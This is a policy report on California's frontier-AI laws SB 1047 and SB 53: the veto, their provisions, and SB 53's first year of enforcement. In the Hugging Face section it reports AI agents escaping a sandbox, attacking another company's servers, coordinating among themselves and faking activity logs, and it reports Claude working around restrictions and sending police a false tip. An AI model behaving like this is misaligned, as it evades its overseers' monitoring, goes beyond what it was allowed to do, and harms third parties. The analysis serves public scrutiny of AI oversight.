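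The bill met almost no resistance from senators. FastDemocracy's bill record, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), shows committee votes of 9–0, 11–0 and 5–0. The full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May. Trade associations had opposed it from early on, but OpenAI and California's members of Congress had not yet publicly opposed it.

### The August amendments

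Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, most heavily in August. In July, Anthropic had sent a letter offering to support the bill if he changed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* lists some of the company's requests, including abolishing the Frontier Model Division and dropping the references to perjury. On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 3, with a long list of Wiener's amendments. The committee split along party lines, according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED.

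Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained the changes one by one in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table combines the main concessions he describes with Anthropic's requests.

| Before | After | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|
| A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency takes over its main tasks, and a nine-member board oversees that work | Anthropic, and others who feared too much bureaucracy |
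| Civil penalties possible before any harm | Penalties only for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, and others worried about premature enforcement |
| Certificates under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statements of compliance | Anthropic |
| No permanent minimum for fine-tuning | Anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model has no duties | Open-source developers |
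| Uniform public prices for access to models and computing | No pricing rules | Startups and larger companies |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. It mattered to open-source developers, who build on models that larger companies have released for anyone to download and alter. Without a firm minimum for fine-tuning, a small team that adapted one of these models might have taken on the duties of the company that first trained it.

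Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, means doing what a sensible person would have done in the developer's position. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that AI developers already owed the public this duty. On their reading, the amended bill mostly spelled out how to meet an existing obligation, though it also gave the state new powers to enforce it.

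Supporters of stricter rules also won changes to the bill. The March text had called for outside audits only where appropriate. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in 2023 for a pause on training the largest models, wanted audits to be mandatory, and the final bill required them. The August amendments added binding rules for auditors and required developers to publish their safety protocols instead of sending them only to the state.

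The AI critic Gary Marcus told the broadcaster KQED, for its article *California Blinks*, that the final version was so diluted that its value was mainly symbolic. Under that version, the attorney general could collect a penalty only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat, but could still seek an injunction, a court order to stop breaking the law, before anyone was hurt. *California Blinks* therefore overstated the change when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

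### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version sent to Newsom, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. It also covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation.

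The purpose of the duties was to prevent "critical harms", which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
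- other harms of comparable severity

A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol that explained how it would test the model and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol and could redact only trade secrets, confidential information and details that might endanger the public.

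Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model, nor used it internally except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law. A company that used such a model for its own research would therefore have broken the law, even if it never released the model.

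From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement for the attorney general. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning about them. These included the theft of a model's parameters, the failure of important controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

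The bill also regulated companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full speed. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and how they paid, and find out whether they intended to train one.

Only the attorney general could sue for penalties or damages. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could be up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. The bill also protected employees who told the state about violations or unreasonable risks.

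The proposed Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members, including experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, one person from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. The governor would have appointed five members and legislative leaders the other four. The Government Operations Agency's rules on thresholds would have needed the board's approval to take effect.

### Supporters and opponents

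About forty organisations supported the bill by April. Most were AI safety groups or small technology companies, but they also included a council of ironworkers' unions and a chapter of the progressive group Indivisible. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, also backed it. In August Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models, said it was a tough call but he supported the bill.

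Much of the technology industry opposed the bill. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Stanford professors also opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a joint letter whose signatories ranged from the self-described centre-left Chamber of Progress to the free-market R Street Institute.

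In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. It expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years, and welcomed a law that would stop companies from misleading the public about their safety practices. It still worried that the state might use its powers over auditors to dictate technical details. Wiener had also kept the checks on cloud customers, the short deadline for incident reports and the broad whistleblower protections, all of which the company had wanted him to change or remove. Anthropic partly blamed the scale of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who it thought had taken too long to worry about unnecessary burdens.

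OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on the same day, in a letter to Wiener. It argued that regulating frontier models was a matter of national security and should be left to the federal government, which had the necessary experts, and that the country would be less well protected if states competed for them. It thought states should deal with narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help to build data centres. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He had a point, since the letter's argument would have applied to almost any state law on frontier models, yet by 2026 OpenAI was endorsing such a law in Illinois.

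The members of Congress who opposed the bill were Democrats. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to support legal duties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also said that the bill neglected proven harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, in favour of hypothetical ones, and that developers would stop releasing open-source versions of their models if they were liable for what other people did with them.

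Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) pointed out that some thirty other AI bills were before the legislature, several of them about the harms Lofgren had listed. Lofgren had also warned that companies might leave the state. Wiener answered that moving would not exempt them from the bill, because it applied to any developer that did business in California.

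On 15 August Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California, including Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and Scott Peters, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described this as a rare intervention in state politics. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, separately called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed. She denied a suggestion in Politico that the prospect of a race between Wiener and her daughter for her seat had influenced her position.

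In a further letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged that they had vigorously defended other California laws against federal preemption, including the state's privacy laws and its special status on car emissions. They thought AI was different because it had international reach and the United States had a lead over China to protect. California's Democrats in Congress were evidently willing to defend the state's right to make technology law when they approved of the law.

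Wiener answered the federal argument by saying that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation in decades, apart from its ban on TikTok. Anthropic agreed that in theory these risks might be best handled in Washington, but doubted that Congress would act in time, and so far it has not. Soon after the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation tested the opponents' commitment. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* describes how the group wrote to the California members of Congress who had asked for the veto and urged them to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, starting with whistleblower protections.

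Support for the bill in the state legislature was largely Democratic. Of the 48 Assembly members who voted for it on 28 August, 46 were Democrats and two, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, were Republicans. But prominent congressional Democrats opposed the bill, and Musk was on the same side as a progressive campaign group, so it was not yet clearly a partisan issue nationally.

### Regulating models or regulating uses

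In his veto message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not that system was working in a high-risk environment, making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

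These complaints call for different remedies. A legislature can lower the threshold and regulate more developers if small models are dangerous, but if the danger lies in how people use AI, it should regulate the hospital, bank or employer that uses a model, whatever the model's size. Opponents had used both arguments. The Chamber of Commerce coalition wrote in the spring that treating size as a measure of risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group that signed the joint letter, objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

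Supporters replied that catastrophic capabilities come with scale. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, though performance on any one task is harder to predict. Tests of models trained with around 10^25 operations had found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Nobody could rule out such capabilities in a model trained with ten times as many operations without testing it. On this argument, the threshold only determines which developers have to test. A developer whose tests found nothing alarming could release its model, but would still have to publish a protocol and pay for audits.

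A general-purpose model also has no single use that a regulator could examine in advance. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A legislature can ban that use, but making biological weapons is already a crime, and a rule about AI will not deter someone willing to commit it. The developer is best placed to discover the capability and block it before release. Regulating uses makes much more sense for hiring or lending, where the user is an identifiable company that a regulator can inspect and fine.

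Lofgren and Eshoo offered a better alternative than Newsom did for preventing attacks with biological and chemical weapons. They wanted federal controls on the physical tools and materials needed to build these weapons. Such controls could stop an attacker who used any AI model, including a foreign one, or none. They would do much less against cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer.

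Newsom had a stronger case about small models. Biden's executive order had set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. At 10^23 operations, it was a thousand times lower than the general threshold. SB 1047 had no equivalent. Four months after the veto, DeepSeek released R1, which would very probably have fallen outside the bill because it cost so little to train.

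The $100 million minimum would have made this problem worse over time. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations and remain outside the law. The agency could have lowered the operations threshold, but models that cost less than the minimum would still not have been covered. The March text had dealt with the problem, if clumsily, by covering models whose performance matched that of a 10^26 model from 2024. Industry complained that nobody could tell what this meant in practice, and the final bill left it out.

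However, the size threshold alone cannot explain the veto, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the same compute threshold. A bill that also covered smaller models would surely have met more opposition from the startups and researchers who feared SB 1047.

Other explanations are plausible but hard to confirm. Both sides lobbied Newsom's office heavily during September. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that officials without the technical knowledge to predict the bill's effects may have decided that a veto was safer. Newsom also had national ambitions, and some observers wondered whether he wanted to avoid making enemies in the AI industry. He signed 17 other AI bills that year, so he did not oppose regulating the industry in general.

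### The governor's power to stop the bill

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave its final approval by 30 to 9 the next day. (Wiener's press releases give slightly different totals.) Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, where 15 members had not voted. Legislators can abstain to avoid opposing a popular bill, but on an override abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The legislature never held an override vote, and it has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

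The bill's opponents understood that they could lose every vote in the legislature and still win by persuading Newsom to veto it. The eight House Democrats wrote to him before the Assembly's last committee had voted, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to him a week later, and the technology coalition published its letter on the day of the Assembly vote.

Wiener and the bill's sponsors had spent a year negotiating with companies, academics and legislators, but by Wiener's account the governor's office took no part. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms while the text could still be changed. That became impossible once the legislature adjourned at the end of August. A California governor can sign or veto a policy bill but cannot amend it, so even an objection that a few paragraphs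 could have resolved was enough to delay the law by a year.

The wide margins also made the bill look safer than it was. The 32–1 vote in May came before the bill's most influential critics had spoken. Support then weakened at almost every stage. Assembly committees passed the bill 8–0, 9–1 and 11–3, and nine senators opposed it at the end. A governor watching these votes had reason to think a veto would do him little political harm in the legislature.

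In his veto message, Newsom rejected the idea that California had no role in addressing frontier AI's national security risks, and said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He appointed a group of experts to advise on a new approach, and Wiener said he would work with them when the legislature returned.

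## SB 53: what California enacted and what its first year showed

The experts Newsom appointed after the veto published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around it. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. They have to publish their safety plans, follow them and report certain accidents, but nobody has to approve a model before release or audit its developer.

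The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked another company's servers. State officials concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

### The working group and its report

Three people led the working group: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* points out that Li also runs a $1 billion AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that had lobbied against SB 1047.

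Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took no position on any particular bill. It addressed how to legislate when the possible harm is very large and the evidence for it is thin, a problem that had run through the argument over SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a later Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, calls this an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to a serious danger. In 2024, Lofgren had stressed the risk of acting early and Wiener the risk of waiting.

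The working group proposed starting with laws that produce evidence. Because companies know far more about their models than the state does, the state would let them design their own safety practices. In return, companies would have to disclose those practices and the evidence behind them, and public bodies could check their claims. The group called this "trust but verify". One of its historical examples was tobacco, whose manufacturers knew smoking was harmful long before they admitted it. A duty to disclose might have made their research public years earlier.

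Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice slightly more useful help with virology than the last one did. That result alone would hardly justify a ban. But if every large developer has to publish such results with each release, legislators can see how quickly the help is improving and write a rule that fits the risk. Brookings similarly described California's approach as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. The approach works only if companies disclose unfavorable results and legislators still have time to act on them.

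Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a modest bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he added the transparency duties, citing the working group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

According to a California Assembly analysis, a committee amended the bill that summer to require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model during a critical incident, but the enacted law has no such requirement. Legislators also removed a duty, starting in 2030, to hire independent auditors, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press report, attributed the weakening of the law to technology industry lobbying.

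### Who has to do what

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold. As the Future of Privacy Forum notes, this means a developer can have duties before it finishes its first frontier model. Large frontier developers must meet all of the law's requirements, while smaller ones only have to publish basic information about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk.

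The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or an act like murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

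A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the framework must explain, among other things, how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, how it uses national and international standards, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it governs its own use of them. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

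SB 53 sets no minimum standard for assessing or managing catastrophic risks. According to a later California Assembly analysis, developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they do so. A company could set a very high threshold for alarm and still comply fully, as long as it described that threshold accurately.

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role outside evaluators played.

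Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the Cal OES page for collecting reports. This requirement is one of the law's more original parts, because companies usually have better models in-house than they sell, and outsiders have no other regular way to learn what those models might do.

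Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
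- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The law also protects some whistleblowers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it covers disclosures to regulators or employers about violations of the act, or about dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. But it protects only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's servers and finds evidence of an escape would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a second Public Press article, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility in this way and weakened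 safeguards that critics of the industry wanted.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Violations include missing a report, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and it is trivial for OpenAI or Google unless the attorney general can show many violations.

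| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, enacted in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, and specific enough for an outsider to check | Yes, with required topics but no set standard | Kept, looser |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
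| Checks on customers who rent large computing clusters | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Kept, slower and narrower |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Kept, narrower |
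| Reports on internal use | None, though risky internal use was illegal | Regular confidential summaries | Added |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for later violations, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Smaller, but available earlier |

The last row is the one respect in which SB 53 is clearly stricter.

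### Compliance in the first half of 2026

SB 53 does not require developers to register, so there is no official list of companies that must comply. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025, shortly before the deadline. On its reporting page, Cal OES acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but says that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

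OpenAI faced the first public allegation of a violation within six weeks. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

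OpenAI disputed this. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, an ability it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown.

The dispute shows what enforcing SB 53 involves. The attorney general would have to prove only that OpenAI had broken its own rule, not that the model was dangerous. But OpenAI wrote the rule, and a company that words its rules loosely can more easily argue afterwards that it complied. No penalty appears to have followed.

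The incident reports are confidential, so the public does not know how many the state has received. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, notes that the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing annual anonymised summaries by 1 January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

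### The attack on Hugging Face

Bauer-Kahan's hearing was about an incident that began inside OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, the company was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. The agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

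*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, and took the answers to the test. OpenAI's researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The agents got online by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

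Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible. KQED reported that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research later examined the episode. Mission Local reported that they found around 1,200 agents had discovered a message board that agents were using to communicate, about 700 had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their activity logs.

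The attack was very close to what Wiener had been warning about. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena found each of its conditions uncertain. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The attack took place during a test, though OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape. Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet because the actual harm was so far from mass injury or destruction.

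The evidence of deception became much stronger in late August, after Snow had spoken, when METR and Redwood reported the faked logs. Faking a log is a fairly direct way to subvert a developer's monitoring. Officials could still reasonably disagree about whether the risk was catastrophic. Stealing test answers is far less serious than causing 50 deaths, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control, and OpenAI's agents had done both.

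The reporting duty is also flawed because a developer often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or what an incident implies about future risk, until it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes reporting depend on facts that the reports are supposed to uncover. They would require reports of surprising events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures, even if no one was hurt. They also point out that the law requires a report to contain little more than a date and a short summary. A report that met only those requirements would have given California less information than OpenAI's blog did.

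Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. It probably would have, but this is less certain than he made it sound. SB 1047 did not require an injury, but an incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, which raises much the same question as SB 53. SB 1047's other provisions are a stronger argument for it. Independent auditors would have been inspecting OpenAI since the start of 2026, and OpenAI would have had to take reasonable care with models it used only internally if they posed a risk of critical harm.

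OpenAI decided what outsiders could examine. It limited METR and Redwood to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those cases or an earlier one in May, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website.

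Anthropic published another disclosure in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, so again only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Working around a restriction might count as subverting a developer's controls, but the law also requires deception, and an action with minimal effects will seldom show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

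In one of these cases, Claude submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip might have deceived the police, but only deception of the developer counts under the law. Based on the published facts, Anthropic probably did not have to report any of these cases to California as a critical safety incident. The argument for reporting would be stronger if Claude had hidden its actions from Anthropic's own monitors.

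### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta could begin investigating without an incident report. His office opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September and soon served the company with an investigative subpoena, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2026). On 16 November he announced a lawsuit.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight. It says the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of an escape in the weeks before. It also says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI can contest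 these allegations in court, but the alleged total is far higher than the handful of incidents the public had heard about.

Much of the complaint is about information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) highlights the charge that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by withholding details about the full range of incidents. According to Bonta's lawyers, the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, the "verify" half of the working group's formula was failing even when the state used its ordinary investigative powers.

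The complaint's caption lists California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than frontier AI. Some of the allegations still resemble violations of SB 53, notably that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta may have chosen the older laws for practical reasons. SB 53 provides for modest civil penalties, while he is also seeking an injunction and nuisance abatement, which would allow a court to make OpenAI change how it tests models.

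California's lawsuit somewhat weakens the claim that the state was powerless without SB 1047. The state could sue over dangerous testing under general law, as it could have before SB 53. But it sued four months after the attack, and only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed the attack.

### Whether publication changes conduct

The most common criticism of SB 53 is that it only writes down what companies were already doing, and there is good evidence for this. The state's reporting page describes published frameworks as existing industry practice. The New Republic reported that OpenAI asked Newsom to treat the company as compliant because it had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI. If a company can hope to comply through a commitment it has already made elsewhere, the law is unlikely to require much that is new.

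Defenders of the law reply that companies can easily abandon voluntary promises. The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. In July 2026, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, which regularly grades nine leading AI companies on safety, had warned that many were quietly walking back such commitments.

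How far SB 53 prevents this depends on how a company does it. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to hold back any model with dangerous biological capabilities until outside experts have tested its safeguards. It might then find that a new model has those capabilities when a competitor is about to release something similar.

If the developer releases the model without the promised tests and without changing its framework, it breaks the law and may face a penalty. Falsely telling the public that it followed the framework is a further violation. Deleting the framework would also be illegal. But the developer can rewrite the framework to remove the promise, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and then legally release the model.

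SB 53 therefore punishes a company for secretly breaking its commitments but allows it to withdraw them openly. This still has some value, because a company that drops a safeguard has to explain why in public, where journalists, customers and legislators can object, and its own staff may object first. But the reply to the critics goes too far if it suggests that the law prevents companies from changing their commitments.

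The law may also encourage companies to promise less. Before 2026, an ambitious framework was good publicity and carried little legal risk. Now the attorney general can enforce each specific commitment, so a cautious lawyer will advise keeping the framework vague. Nobody has yet measured whether frameworks have become vaguer since SB 53 passed. Minimum standards would reduce the problem because companies would have to meet them whatever their frameworks said.

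Judging by its first year, the law has had some effect on what companies have to write down but little visible effect on how they behave. It gave the Midas Project's complaint a legal basis it would not have had in 2025. It also created the confidential summaries on internal use, which may prove to be its most valuable product, though only a few officials can judge whether they are. During the Hugging Face episode, however, nearly everything the public learned came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary statements, researchers OpenAI had admitted on its own terms, or the state's lawsuit.

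In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Besides embarrassment over the attack it had disclosed, the company had a forthcoming model, Astra, to worry about. Less than a month after that disclosure, it said Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI paused some of its internal work on the model until it had better security.

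### The Carnegie report and the next set of rules

*Trust but Verify* came out on 10 November 2026, six days before the lawsuit. In it, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. They advise California on questions the statute leaves open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over all the work of developing better AI.

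Their defence deserves some caution because several of them helped design the approach. Cuéllar had co-led the working group, and Scott Singer, the lead writer of *Trust but Verify*, had also been a lead writer of the 2025 report. Still, their call for more evaluators and better incident reports implies a fairly serious criticism, that the state cannot yet verify much.

By the time the report appeared, a number of its contributors had changed jobs:

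| Contributor | Role in the report | New employer |
|---|---|---|
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Writing group | Anthropic |
| Dean Ball | Advisory group | OpenAI |
| Stephen Clare | Writing group | Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work |
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Writing group | Coefficient Giving |
| Michael Chen | Writing group | California Office of Emergency Services |

Dafoe argued in 2020 that the main product of research is people who can help when a decision arrives. Chen, who had studied how to implement the law and then went to work for the office that receives the reports, is an example. Two other members of the writing group, Kevin Wei and Sophie Williams, work at GovAI, which grew out of Dafoe's centre at Oxford, so its researchers were now advising on the details of a state statute.

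The other moves are harder to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from hiring people who understand the law well, and the public may benefit too if those people improve how the companies comply. But the state has far fewer such people than the companies do and pays less, and its officials need that expertise to check the companies' claims.

Newsom had meanwhile moved towards SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described as reviving parts of the bill. He had also recently signed two laws on auditing. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require people who audit AI systems to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers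 to have an audit.

The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them. The state would set mandatory baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Independent experts would test models during training, development and deployment. Companies would report more kinds of incident and would need a verified way to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, a power that SB 1047 did not include.

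None of these recommendations is law. Moses notes that a California bill ordinarily takes effect in the January after it passes and that one taking effect sooner needs a two-thirds vote. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature will have to negotiate any new bill with his successor.

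## Frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois took most of their frontier AI rules from California's SB 53, in many places word for word. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble the California law. Illinois built on both laws and added a yearly audit. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

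### How New York came to copy California

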